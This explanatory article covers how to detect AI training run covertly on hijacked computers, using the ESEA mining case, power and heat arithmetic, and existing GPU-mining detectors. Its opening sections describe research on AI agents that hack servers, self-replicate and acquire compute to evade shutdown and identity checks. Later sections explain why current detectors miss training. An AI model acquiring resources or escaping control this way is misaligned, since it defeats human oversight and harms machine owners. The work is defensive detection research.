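# Detecting hidden AI training on hijacked personal computers and cloud accounts

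## What hidden training is and what it leaves to see

Hidden training is training an AI model on someone else's computer or cloud account without that person's permission. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that gaming PCs use to draw images and that cloud companies rent out by the hour. Criminals have hijacked such hardware for years for cryptomining, which means running repeated calculations to earn cryptocurrency. Cryptomining without the owner's permission is called cryptojacking, and security researchers have built many tools to detect it. Research on detecting hidden training is newer and there is much less of it, so much of the evidence comes from related cases.

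The term "hidden training" also describes related cases that involve no theft. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) studies a customer who rents GPUs legitimately but disguises training as another job, and a data-centre operator who hides training from a regulator. Its measurements are still relevant here because a chip behaves the same way whoever pays for it.

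### Who would do it

Training on hijacked machines appeals to criminals because they don't pay for the computing. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of one A100, a common data-centre GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour. Eight of them for a month would cost roughly $6,000 to $12,000, and serious training runs use far more than eight. But cryptocurrency mining earns money immediately, while training produces a model that the thief must still find a use for. Someone with a few hundred hijacked gaming PCs therefore seems to have a better reason to mine than to train.

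The other candidate is an AI system acting on its own. Air and colleagues credit the research group METR with defining this threat in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The reasoning is that an agent with a long task does better if it survives longer and controls more resources. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts obtaining money or computing power among four abilities that such an agent would need. In *RepliBench*, AISI's tests of those abilities, models could already navigate cloud companies' websites and rent machines of a suitable size, but they failed the identity check completely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed identity checks as an obstacle in February 2026. An agent that hijacks a machine avoids those checks. In experiments that Air and colleagues published in May, agents broke into servers and installed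 working copies of a model there. One chain of copies ran across four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help. The agents were following instructions, and each server had a planted flaw and no defences, so the experiments don't show whether agents would do this unprompted. Air and colleagues also expect the hard part outside the laboratory to be finding vulnerable machines with big enough GPUs.

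The copies in that experiment only ran inference, which, unlike training, uses a finished model to get answers without changing it. Air and colleagues mention that a runaway system might also train, using distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) to get by on cheaper hardware. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders could detect AI systems beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) give a reason it might not need to. Models now gain much of their ability from extra computation while answering, so an agent could buy access to a commercial model and need neither copied weights nor training hardware. If they are right, training is one of the less likely uses of a stolen GPU. It would also be one of the more worrying, because it could produce a model that no developer has ever tested. As of June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed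 case of an AI system operating outside human control in the sense they study.

### One training step

To train a language model, for example, a program loads a batch of text, cut into tokens (pieces of words), and runs it through the model's layers to predict each next token. This is called the forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes. In training, the program then measures how wrong the predictions were and works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. These values are the gradients. This backward pass takes about twice the computation of the forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari note, so the two together take about three times as much as the forward pass alone. Finally, a routine called the optimiser uses the gradients to adjust each parameter slightly, and the program loads the next batch. A long run repeats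 this cycle many thousands of times.

Rahman and Tajdari rely heavily on that backward pass. Software can rearrange or slow the work, but someone who wants a trained model has to do the arithmetic somewhere, and that takes energy.

Training on several machines adds another stage, gradient synchronisation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes the most common arrangement, in which every machine keeps a full copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and then synchronises with the others, traditionally at every step. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the traffic for a standard method: with *N* machines, each one sends and receives 2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradients. For a model of 1 billion parameters with 2-byte gradients and eight machines, that is 3.5 GB out and 3.5 GB in per step, which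 no ordinary home connection could keep up with. Newer methods let the copies differ for a while and synchronise up to 500 times less often, according to Kryś and colleagues. They cite INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on GPUs on different continents, whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

### One mining cycle

Mining is a much simpler loop. Most miners join a mining pool, a server that hands out work to many machines and shares the earnings. *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol* (2017) describes how the pool usually assigns a job and the miner sends back short results called shares. The job is a small piece of data and a target. The miner adds a number to the data, runs the result through a hash function (a calculation whose output nobody can predict without running it) and checks whether the output is below the target. It almost never is, so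 the miner changes the number and tries again, millions of times a second on some coins, until an attempt succeeds and it can send a share.

Very little of this crosses the network. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recorded mining traffic for seven currencies. Its Ethereum Classic capture contained 55,296 packets over 3,174 minutes, or about 17 a minute, although Bitcoin produced nearly a thousand a minute.

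Mining and training can keep a GPU equally busy, but only training depends on results carried over from one round to the next. Each hash attempt is independent of the one before, so a mining machine that is switched off loses a fraction of one job. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so a training run has to save its state to disk from time to time or risk losing everything to a reboot. For a model of 1 billion parameters, a full save takes about 12 GB. The thief also has to bring in training data and, at the end, get the model out, whereas mining has no equivalent of the saved states, the training data or the finished model.

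### What has to fit in memory

The memory on a graphics card, VRAM, limits what a hijacked machine can train. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models onto GPUs, gives the usual breakdown of how training uses this memory. It assumes mixed-precision training, which does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keeps a more exact 32-bit copy of the parameters for the updates. It also assumes the widely used optimiser Adam, which stores two running averages for every parameter.

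| What the GPU holds | Bytes per parameter | For 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 2 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 2 GB |
| Parameters, 32-bit copy | 4 | 4 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 | 4 GB |
| Adam's average of their squares | 4 | 4 GB |
| Total | 16 | 16 GB |

Inference needs only the first row, plus some working space. Training needs eight times as much as that row before it processes any tokens. It then needs more memory for activations, the intermediate results from the forward pass that the backward pass reuses. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) counts activations separately from the 16 bytes, along with temporary buffers and memory lost to fragmentation. This extra memory can be large. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 3 GB of weights and needs 24 GB according to the table, but *ZeRO* reports that standard software could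 not train it on a 32 GB card.

This limit is tight for personal computers. Rahman and Tajdari's test machines included a laptop GPU with 6 GB of VRAM and a desktop card with 16 GB. According to the table, the laptop could hold at most 375 million parameters in training and the desktop 1 billion, which would leave no memory for activations on either machine. A 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, would need 112 GB.

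Legitimate users routinely get around the limit, and one way is to split the model across machines. Giving each machine a full copy, as in the arrangement that Kryś and colleagues describe, saves no memory, so the split has to divide the items listed in the table. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) gives the memory needed per GPU. When *N* GPUs divide everything, each holds 16/*N* bytes per parameter, and when they divide all but the 16-bit parameters, each holds 2 + 14/*N*. By dividing everything, eight GPUs could share the 7-billion-parameter model at 14 GB each. Every GPU then has to fetch the missing pieces from the others as it works, which is routine inside one server but a serious obstacle between machines in different houses. Those machines may do better if each holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next.

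The other way is to train less of the model. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the program freezes the existing parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Frozen parameters need no gradients or optimiser values, so they take only 2 bytes each. If the added parameters amount to 0.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model, or 35 million, the frozen part takes 14 GB and the added part 0.56 GB. The total is about 14.6 GB, compared with 112 GB for full training. Compressing the frozen part to 4 bits per parameter reduces the total to about 4 GB, which the laptop can hold (again not counting activations). LoRA adjusts an existing model, which may be all the thief wants, but nobody uses it to build a new 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on a laptop.

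Mining some cryptocurrencies, such as Ethereum Classic and Ravencoin, requires keeping a table of a few gigabytes in VRAM, because every hash attempt depends on lookups in it. Even a card that could train only a very small model in full has enough memory for this. Monero, the currency that cryptojackers mine most often, hardly uses the graphics card. Its hash function suits ordinary processors and uses about 2 GB of main memory, so a machine infected with a Monero miner will usually have a busy CPU and an idle GPU.

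An observer can't tell what a program is doing from its memory use alone, because programs often take more memory than they need. Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, ran a popular mining program on a 12 GB card and found that it occupied over 96% of the VRAM. Training software also tends to reserve memory in bulk, so a nearly full card could be mining or training.

### Who is placed to notice

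Five kinds of observer stand around a hijacked machine, and each has a different piece of the picture.

| Observer | What they can observe | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Heat, fan noise, a sluggish machine, the electricity or cloud bill | Which program is responsible, unless they go looking |
| Security software on the machine | Running programs, files, GPU readings | Anything an intruder with full control has falsified |
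| Wall meter or smart plug | Power draw of the whole computer | The GPU's share of it, and the program |
| Home network operator | Volume, timing and destination of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic, and all activity inside the computer |
| Cloud provider | Account activity, rented machines, charges, traffic and often GPU readings | What the customer meant to authorise |

The richest of these views is from inside the machine. NVIDIA's cards report on themselves through a software library called NVML, and Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second, among them power, temperature, memory in use and the traffic between the card and the rest of the computer. Readings of this kind, known as telemetry, do not reveal the model or the data. They are also only as trustworthy as the software that passes them on. Rahman and Tajdari say as much about their dishonest data-centre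 operator: the method depends on hardware that prevents anyone from altering the numbers. An intruder with full control of a home PC poses the same difficulty. A smart plug has far less to report, but somebody who has broken in over the internet cannot easily reach it. (Rahman and Tajdari used one to check the power figures from their desktop card.)

Network operators commonly fight cryptocurrency mining by blocking the addresses of known pools. Shi and colleagues describe how this becomes less effective when pools change address or are private, when relays stand between miner and pool, and when encryption prevents inspection of the content. Blocking is of little use against hidden training, because there is no public list of the addresses that such runs connect to. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies might detect a run split across several of them from the volume of data a group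 of machines exchanges and the addresses it communicates with, but only if the companies share what they know.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that an AI system running entirely on local hardware leaves almost no evidence for an outside investigator, because there is no bill and no intermediary company keeping logs. A hijacked cloud account leaves more evidence because the provider meters usage in order to charge for it.

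### Why heavy load does not identify the job

A GPU turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, whatever it is calculating. A room thermometer or a monthly electricity bill therefore shows how hard the machine worked but almost nothing about what it computed. The card's own load reading can also mislead. Tanana's mining programs kept the GPU about 92% busy with little variation, but so did FurMark, a legitimate program for stress-testing graphics cards.

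More frequent readings help because different jobs produce different patterns of activity. A training run may pause to load data, save its state or wait for other machines, and those pauses can show up in readings taken every second but would be lost in an hourly average. That detail separates training from mining or gaming, but not stolen training from permitted training, which may use the same software and produce the same pattern. Air and colleagues make this point about the AI copies in their experiment, noting that large model transfers and new GPU processes are visible but also routine wherever people work with AI. One security engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues had watched years of attempts to automatically flag unusual behaviour on servers and said "we never really succeeded", though signatures of known threats had worked better.

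The rarity of hidden training makes this worse. Every detector has a false-positive rate, the share of innocent workloads that it wrongly flags. Suppose a provider watches 10,000 busy GPUs, one of which is running hidden training, and uses a detector that never misses and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will raise about 101 alarms, and about 100 of them will be false. To find the real one, somebody has to learn what each flagged machine was supposed to be doing, which can take days of asking around on a cluster that dozens of researchers share. The owner of a gaming PC who has never trained a model already knows that the PC shouldn't be training one.

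## Hijacked personal computers: heat, fan noise and power bills

The owner of a hijacked PC may notice that it is running hot and loud long before any security company learns of the intrusion. A cryptocurrency-mining case from 2013 gives the clearest record of what owners notice and how long they take to find the cause.

### The ESEA case

ESEA was a subscription service that ran competitions in video games such as Counter-Strike for $6.95 a month. Players had to install its anti-cheat software, which had full administrative access to their computers so that it could check for forbidden programs. In April 2013 the software began mining Bitcoin on players' graphics cards, which required no break-in because players had already installed and trusted it.

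The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed that November, dates the mining from 12 to 30 April. The code checked for mouse movement, among other things, and mined only when the player was away. According to the complaint, the developer Sean Hunczak collected the coins in at least four bitcoin wallets, sold them for dollars and put the money in a personal bank account. Help Net Security's *E-sports to pay $1M to settle covert Bitcoin mining complaint* reported the state's estimate that ESEA took control of about 14,000 computers and made about $3,500 in two weeks. ESEA's own final count was $3,713.55, or about 27 cents per computer. The state may have counted everyone who had the software, including people whose machines mined little or nothing, since CIO reported at the time that ESEA advertised a membership of "14,000+".

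WeLiveSecurity's *PC game service admits to serving up Bitcoin mining malware* (2013) quotes a player who wrote on ESEA's forum that for two days his GPU had been over 90% busy while the computer was idle. Its temperature was in the high 60s to low 70s Celsius, which he called "hot for my card". Kotaku found one player whose card had stayed above 90 °C and now produced video errors, and another whose card had reached 93 °C but seemed fine. TechNewsWorld's *ESEA Users’ Systems Plundered in Bitcoin Mining Scam* reports that players also complained of crashes and antivirus warnings.

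These symptoms showed that something was wrong, but somebody still had to open up the program to find out what. On 1 May a player extracted the contents of the ESEA client and posted a thread titled "WARNING YOU ARE BEING MINED", as told in GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey*. Inside was a miner that used OpenCL, a standard way to run general calculations on graphics cards. (Press reports credit the discovery to at least three different forum names, so several players may have been investigating at once.)

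ESEA's co-founder Eric Thunberg first said that the miner was an abandoned April Fools' idea, that a server restart had switched it on 48 hours earlier, and that it had earned about $280. Players replied that their antivirus programs had been flagging the client for longer than that. A few hours later Thunberg admitted that the mining went back to 14 April and had earned $3,602.21, according to PC Gamer's *ESEA release malware into public client, forcing users to farm Bitcoins*. The company then blamed one employee, who it said had misused test code for personal gain, but New Jersey alleged that Thunberg had supervised Hunczak and let him develop the miner on company time.

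The case ended in two settlements that November. ESEA agreed to pay $1 million, but the state suspended $675,000 of that for ten years on condition of good behaviour. The remaining $325,000 was nearly 90 times what the mining had earned. The company also had to get explicit permission before putting code on anyone's computer and submit to independent privacy audits for ten years. Hunczak settled for $60,000, with $40,000 suspended. Neither settlement was an admission of guilt, and Thunberg told PCGamesN that ESEA did not agree with the attorney general's account.

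Three players had already sued in California. According to Kotaku, they said the mining had ruined their graphics cards, which cost about $300 each to replace, and had added $30 to their electricity bills that month.

The miner ran for more than two weeks on computers whose owners were unusually likely to notice. Gamers often monitor their graphics card's temperature, and these gamers shared a forum where they could compare complaints and a program they could suspect. If someone hijacked a few thousand unrelated PCs, each owner would have a noisy computer but no shared forum or program to connect it to the others.

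### From load to noise

A graphics card's chip warms up until it loses heat to the room as fast as it produces it. For a given fan speed, the temperature follows a simple rule:

chip temperature = room temperature + power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance here means the number of degrees each watt adds to the chip's temperature. In *Hidden Risks of Unmonitored GPUs in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Puspa and Chowdhury (2026) ran two demanding programs at once on an RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card, and its temperature levelled off at 73 to 74 °C. NVIDIA rates that card at 115 W. If the card drew all of that in a room at 22 °C, its thermal resistance was about 0.45 °C per watt. At 60 W, with the fans at the same speed, the chip would have settled near 49 °C.

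In practice, the card's controller speeds up the fans as the chip gets hotter, which lowers the thermal resistance and keeps the temperature within limits. The owner hears the fans get louder. As a rule of thumb, doubling a fan's speed adds about 15 decibels, and people hear an increase of 10 decibels as roughly twice as loud. If the fans can't keep up, the card slows itself down to avoid damage.

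All the heat from a PC ends up in the room. A PC drawing 450 W warms the room about as much as a small electric heater on a low setting, which is enough to notice in a closed bedroom by morning.

A modern game can load the graphics card as heavily as mining does, so a hot card, loud fans and a warm room are not suspicious during an evening of gaming. They are much harder to explain at four in the morning. Many recent cards stop their fans completely when the chip is cool, so an untouched PC should be close to silent. An antivirus scan or a system update can also make an idle machine noisy, but these mostly use the main processor and rarely last all night.

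ESEA's miner was harder to detect because it would have stopped when the owner came back and moved the mouse. By the time they opened a monitoring program, GPU use could have looked normal. Heat lasts longer than the load because the metal of the cooler takes time to cool. A monitoring program that keeps a history, or a smart plug that records the computer's power use overnight, is more useful than checking for leftover heat.

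### What it adds to the bill

Suppose a hijacked gaming PC draws 450 W at the wall with its graphics card at full load. Over 24 hours it would use 0.45 kW × 24 h = 10.8 kWh. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, forecast that the average household customer would use 10,513 kWh in 2026, or 28.8 kWh a day. The PC would add about 37% to that household's consumption.

The share varies widely between homes. The table uses state figures from EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* and regional figures from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

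| Household | Average use per day | What 10.8 kWh would add |
|---|---|---|
| US average, 2026 forecast | 28.8 kWh | 37% |
| Pacific states, summer 2026 forecast | 21.5 kWh | 50% |
| Hawaii, 2022 | 16.9 kWh | 64% |
| Louisiana, 2022 | 40.5 kWh | 27% |

EIA expected the average residential electricity price to be 18.2 cents per kWh in 2026 (Facilities Dive, 2026). At that price, the extra electricity would cost $1.97 a day, or $59 over 30 days. At the Pacific states' summer price of just over 26 cents, 30 days would cost about $85.

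These figures are close to worst cases because they assume a powerful PC that would otherwise have been off and now runs at full load all day. If the hidden job ran only during 16 idle hours, it would use 7.2 kWh a day. A more modest PC drawing 200 W would use 4.8 kWh a day even if it never stopped, or about 17% of the US average. A 450 W machine mining without a break for all 19 days would have used 205 kWh, so the ESEA players' claim of $30 implies a price of about 15 cents per kWh. A $30 cost is possible for a powerful PC that its owner hardly touched, but it looks high for most players.

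Even a large increase can be hard to notice in a monthly bill. EIA forecasts that the average home will use about 9 kWh more a day from July to September than from April to June, mostly because of air conditioning. Someone whose PC started running hidden jobs in late June could easily blame the higher bill on the weather. Hourly readings from a smart meter make this mistake less likely, because air conditioning switches on and off with the temperature, while a PC at full load adds a nearly constant amount all night.

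### When the owner is using the card

If the hidden job doesn't stop when the owner needs the card, it has to share the card with whatever the owner is running. Puspa and Chowdhury (2025), in *GPU in the Blind Spot*, measured the effect of sharing on an RTX 2060, an older gaming card. They were studying roadside traffic cameras, so the legitimate job was a program that uses the AI model YOLOv8 to analyse several video streams. They ran T-Rex, a common cryptocurrency mining program, in the background. The video program processed 50% fewer images per second, and power use rose by up to 90%.

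The increase in watts was probably modest. NVIDIA rates the standard RTX 2060 at 160 W. If the card stayed within that limit while its power use rose by 90%, the video program alone was using at most about 84 W, and the miner added at most about 76 W. Over a full day, 76 W comes to 1.8 kWh, a sixth of the amount in the household example. A miner on a card that is already busy is therefore fairly hard to notice from the electricity bill, though easy to notice by watching the screen.

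The loss can also be greater than half. In their 2026 test on the RTX 4060, Puspa and Chowdhury ran a competing program that repeatedly launched heavy calculations, and the video program dropped from about 119 frames per second to about 31. It stayed there until the competing program ended, then recovered. GPU use was close to 100% throughout, yet nothing crashed and the system reported no fault. The competing program wasn't described as a miner, and any sufficiently heavy job, including AI training, can slow the owner's programs this much.

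A gamer would immediately notice a fall from 119 to 31 frames per second, but somebody answering email might not, since office programs and most web pages need little from the graphics card. A user study in *The Risks of WebGL* (2019) supports this. WebGL lets web pages use the graphics card, and the researchers secretly ran miners in visitors' browsers, then asked about performance. Among people whose main processor was mining, 60% said their computer had become worse, compared with about 15% of those whose graphics card was mining. The comparison is somewhat biased in the graphics card's favor, because the researchers chose gentler settings for it and it mined at less than half the speed. Still, the study suggests that many people would not notice a moderate load on their graphics card.

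### What training would change

None of these cases involved training, but training would cause most of the same symptoms. A training run that keeps the card busy would use about as much electricity as mining, produce similar heat and fan noise, and slow down games. A thief could make these symptoms less noticeable by running the job more slowly.

Antivirus programs flagged the ESEA client, and many of them recognise common miners, but they might not flag hidden training. The standard software for training models is legitimate and millions of people use it, so an antivirus program would be unlikely to flag it for its presence alone. The program might still detect the malware that installed the training software.

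Training would also pause to save its progress, which mining never has to do. An ordinary solid-state drive that writes 500 MB per second would need 24 seconds for the 12 GB save of a 1-billion-parameter model, and an old hard disk perhaps 80 seconds. If the program waits for the save to finish, GPU use falls nearly to zero and then jumps back. A graph of GPU use would show these gaps at the same intervals as the saves. The owner probably wouldn't hear the pauses, because the cooler stays warm for a while and the fans slow down only gradually. The owner may more easily notice the loss of disk space, since ten saves take up 120 GB if nobody deletes them.

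Training differs most from ESEA's mining in how it uses memory. A miner can stop and free all its memory the moment the mouse moves. Training software can also stop between steps, but it has to keep the half-trained model somewhere. If the model stays on the graphics card, the owner returns to a card that is idle but almost full, and the next game they start may stutter or run out of video memory. The program could instead copy everything to the computer's main memory, but for the same 1-billion-parameter model that takes about 16 GB, which is all the main memory many gaming PCs have. Saving to disk before freeing the card takes the 24 seconds just mentioned, while the owner is at the keyboard.

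Full memory on a graphics card is weak evidence of hidden training by itself, since Tanana's miner filled a card's memory too. Memory that stays full while the card is idle and no game or AI program is open is more suspicious. It still doesn't prove that someone is training a model, because a trained model that is loaded but not in use also takes up memory.

### The Mycelium advertisement

That second possibility is closer to what criminals have so far offered to sell. *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, July 2026) describes an advertisement on an underground forum for a botnet framework, which is software for controlling a network of hijacked computers from one place. The advertised software would put those computers to work on AI tasks. Morag works for Flare, a company that monitors such forums for its customers.

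The seller claims that Mycelium records each machine's processor, graphics card, installed AI models and any stolen passwords or keys for commercial AI services, then assigns it suitable jobs. A computer with a stolen key to a model such as Claude might write convincing messages to company executives, while one with its own language model might produce bulk spam. The advertised jobs also include cracking passwords, scanning the internet for targets and developing attacks on them. The AI part is called the "Mind Collective".

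The only evidence for all this is the advertisement. The seller supplied no source code and no proof that the software had ever run, and Morag found no other trace of it in Flare's data or elsewhere. Morag still considers it technically credible, because earlier malware has already done nearly everything on the list separately. That is a reasonable argument that somebody could build Mycelium, but it doesn't show that anybody has, and Morag allows that the advertisement may be a fake. The report's subtitle, "First Ever Witnessed AI-as-a-Service Botnet", overstates the evidence, because no one has seen the botnet working.

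Training is not among the advertised tasks. The seller doesn't say why, but the design suggests a reason. According to the advertisement, Mycelium retries failed jobs and moves work to another machine when one drops out. This works well for tasks that divide into independent pieces, such as guessing passwords or answering separate questions, because another machine can take over a piece if a player switches off the PC. Training steps have to run in order, so the controller would have to keep copies of the model up to date across computers that join and leave without warning.

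If Mycelium works as advertised, what its victims notice would depend on the job. Password cracking can keep a graphics card as busy as mining does, with the same heat and noise. A language model would occupy video memory all the time but work only when a request came in, so the fans might speed up and slow down for no apparent reason. If attackers used only an API key stolen from the machine, it would hardly warm up, because the AI company's computers would do the work.

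Morag advises companies to record the normal processor, memory and GPU use of machines that shouldn't be running heavy jobs, and to look for AI models that nobody remembers installing. A home user can likewise record a PC's idle temperature, video memory use and power draw while it is working normally. The ESEA player who complained about temperatures around 70 °C could tell something was wrong because he knew what was normal for his card. Many other cards normally reach 70 °C under load.

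## Detectors built to catch GPU cryptomining

Most of the automated tools that security researchers have built to detect suspicious activity look specifically for mining. Tools for catching miners on graphics cards are fairly new. Tanana's 2024 review of the field listed only two earlier papers, both from 2023, though it left out an older classifier for research clusters that also covers mining. One of the two papers describes MagTracer, which detects mining from outside the computer by its magnetic field.

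### How MagTracer recognises mining

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) detects mining with a $3 magnetic sensor attached to the side of a PC and connected to a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. The prototype cost about $40, and someone who has taken over the PC through the internet can't tamper with it. Any electric current produces a magnetic field, and a mining GPU can draw up to 30 amperes through its power cables. At that current, the field close to the card is about 100 microteslas, roughly twice the Earth's. Other demanding programs also draw large currents, so MagTracer identifies mining by how regularly the current rises and falls.

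This regularity comes from the hash function. Each attempt at Ethash, which several currencies use, consists of two short calculations and 64 lookups at random places in a table in VRAM. The lookups take most of the time. (Designers made mining depend on memory deliberately, so that specialised mining chips would have less of an advantage.) A GPU has room for only so many attempts at once, so it runs them in batches. Every attempt in a batch does the same work, and Xiao and colleagues found that each new batch produces one peak in the magnetic field. This gives a simple formula:

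peaks per second = hash attempts per second ÷ attempts per batch

The GTX 1080 Ti, an older gaming card, has 28 processing units. Each unit has about 65,500 registers, which hold the numbers in use, and a hash attempt needs about 80 of them, so each unit has room for 819 attempts at once. The card handles attempts in groups of 32, which lowers the figure to 800 per unit, or 22,400 for the whole card. At 33 million attempts per second, the card would produce 1,473 peaks per second, and the sensor recorded a strong signal at about 1,500.

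Xiao and colleagues also ran altered versions of the hash function, and the signal disappeared when they removed either the calculations or the lookups. The optimiser's update in a training step also spends most of its time moving data, so they overstate the case when they describe heavy dependence on memory as unique to mining. Mining is more unusual in repeating one short routine millions of times a second with almost no variation.

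MagTracer was tested on 14 graphics cards, 12 from NVIDIA and two from AMD. It correctly flagged 98.6% of one-second recordings made during mining, and its false-positive rate stayed below 0.7% on every card. It also caught more than 98% of recordings from mining programs and currencies absent from its training data.

The classifier was less reliable on cards it had not been trained on. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on the GTX 1080 Ti alone and tested it on the other 13 models, it detected 83.3% of the mining recordings on average, but only 49% on the RTX 3070. Detection also fell below 50% when a very demanding game ran alongside the miner and took most of the card's time, so a gamer's PC would be easier to check while nobody was playing.

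The false-positive rate averaged 0.31%, which over the 86,400 seconds in a day comes to about 270 false alarms on a computer busy all day with the same mix of innocent programs. The owner could require an alarm to last several seconds, which would remove most of these if they occurred at random. It would help much less if they all came from one program that happens to resemble mining. Jay Abbott, who founded the security company Nellcote, raised this concern with Communications of the ACM and asked for false-positive rates on password-hash cracking and rendering. The tests included cryptography and graphics programs, but Xiao and colleagues published a rate for each card, not for each type of program.

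### Why training counts as innocent

MagTracer's classifier needed examples of innocent work as well as mining, so Xiao and colleagues recorded 80 innocent tasks. These included 11 games and graphics programs, seven video and image encoders or decoders, and 13 deep-learning training jobs. Thirty-six of the 80 tasks kept the GPU more than 99% busy. The training jobs accounted for 9,204 of the 57,820 recordings of innocent tasks, or about 16%.

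Xiao and colleagues therefore counted an alarm during training as an error and fitted the classifier to reduce such errors. Even if every false alarm in the published results had come from a training job, MagTracer would have flagged only about 2% of the training recordings. Hidden training on a PC with this sensor attached would almost certainly set off no lasting alarm.

MagTracer's signal processing also discards the slower rhythm that training might have. During a training step lasting, for example, a quarter of a second, the GPU runs many operations of different lengths. MagTracer first subtracts a moving average over 1.3 milliseconds, which removes changes as slow as the repetition of these steps. It then cuts the signal into pieces of about 13 milliseconds, each far too short to contain a whole step.

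The sensor might still work for detecting AI training. Xiao and colleagues cite a study that used a GPU's magnetic field to identify the layers of a neural network, so the field carries some information about AI work. A detector for hidden training would need different filters, and its builders would have to relabel the examples of AI training from innocent to suspicious.

Like Xiao and colleagues, NVIDIA treats machine-learning training as normal. NVIDIA's *Morpheus Models*, a catalogue of ready-made security models, includes a detector that separates "anomalous" GPU activity, meaning mining and GPU malware, from normal work, for which the catalogue's example is training. According to NVIDIA's *Anomalous Behavior Profiling with Forest Inference Library (FIL) Example*, the detector takes 18 values from the card's telemetry, including memory, load, temperature, power and clock speeds. It calculates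 a probability of mining for each set of values separately, so it can't use patterns over time, such as the pauses when a training run saves its progress. NVIDIA also warns in the guide that mining resembles valid workloads.

NVIDIA (2025) also documents mining detection as an option in its network-management software for data centres. The model file's name contains both "crypto" and "resnet". ResNet is a well-known image-recognition network, so the developers may have used it as their example of legitimate work.

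*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, November 2026) also labels training as normal and mining as an anomaly. It proposes a monitoring chip attached directly to an AI processor, where malware on the main system would have difficulty disabling it. The experiment used ordinary telemetry from an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre card, sampled ten times a second. The training workload drew 349 W, kept the card 99.7% busy and heated it to 66 °C, while the mining workload drew 87 W.

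Benda and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about real mining because they ran no mining software. Their "proxy miner" performed the same matrix multiplication as the training workload but scheduled it differently. While it ran, the card's reported use was 0% and its clock speed was about 2,400 MHz, a combination they treat as a sign of mining. Tanana's real mining programs, however, kept a card about 92% busy. The inference workload also showed 0% use and a high clock speed, so Benda and colleagues had to distinguish it from the proxy miner by the traffic between the card and the rest of the computer. The training workload was also a stand-in, which repeated one multiplication for five minutes and had no model to update or save.

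A data-centre operator has good reason to use a detector that ignores training. Customers rent GPUs mainly for AI work, so a detector that raised an alarm at every training job would be useless there. The owner of a gaming PC may never train anything and could reasonably want a detector that flags training.

### Detectors that run on the computer

The earlier software detectors mostly monitored the main processor. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) used hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as failed memory lookups and wrongly predicted branches. Mining runs the same hash function over and over, so these events occur in characteristic proportions. Gangwal and colleagues recorded counts for 28 kinds of event ten times a second for 30 seconds, then reduced each recording to 336 statistics for a classifier.

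The study compared mining 11 cryptocurrencies with 11 ordinary tasks on two laptops. The ordinary tasks included 3D rendering, the game Team Fortress 2, a Skype call and one machine-learning program, which was again classed as harmless. The better of the two classifiers was right at least 99.9% of the time, and five seconds of data worked nearly as well as 30. But the training and test recordings came from the same ordinary programs, so the result doesn't show how often an unfamiliar game would cause a false alarm. A profile made on one processor model also didn't work on another.

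Gangwal's method depends on the miner running on the main processor, as all of Gangwal's miners did. In *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs*, Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth (2023) detected mining with 96% accuracy from processor counters, but found that this approach failed once the mining moved to the graphics card. They reached 99.86% by adding readings from the card. Tanana lists these readings as fan speed, temperature, power, memory utilisation and GPU utilisation.

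None of these readings is specific to mining, so the classifier's accuracy must come from combining them. Whether it would flag hidden training would depend on which legitimate programs it had been trained on. Tanana also considers some of the readings redundant or unreliable, because fan speed follows temperature, and even the paste between the chip and its cooler can affect temperature.

Tanana's own prototype for Windows looks for a process that keeps the GPU at least 85% busy with little variation, fills at least 96% of the VRAM and takes a steady 3 to 4 GB of main memory. It doesn't use heat. Tanana measured variation by the standard deviation of GPU use, which stayed below 3.1 percentage points for miners and was at least 4.7 for the rendering program Blender and the game Elden Ring. Only memory use distinguished the stress test FurMark from a miner.

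The prototype then caught eight of ten further mining configurations, missing two that varied their load. It also wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, the benchmark PassMark, but not Baldur's Gate 3 or the 3D modelling program Maya. Tanana reports this as a 20% false-positive rate, but five programs are far too few for a reliable estimate. The result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%.

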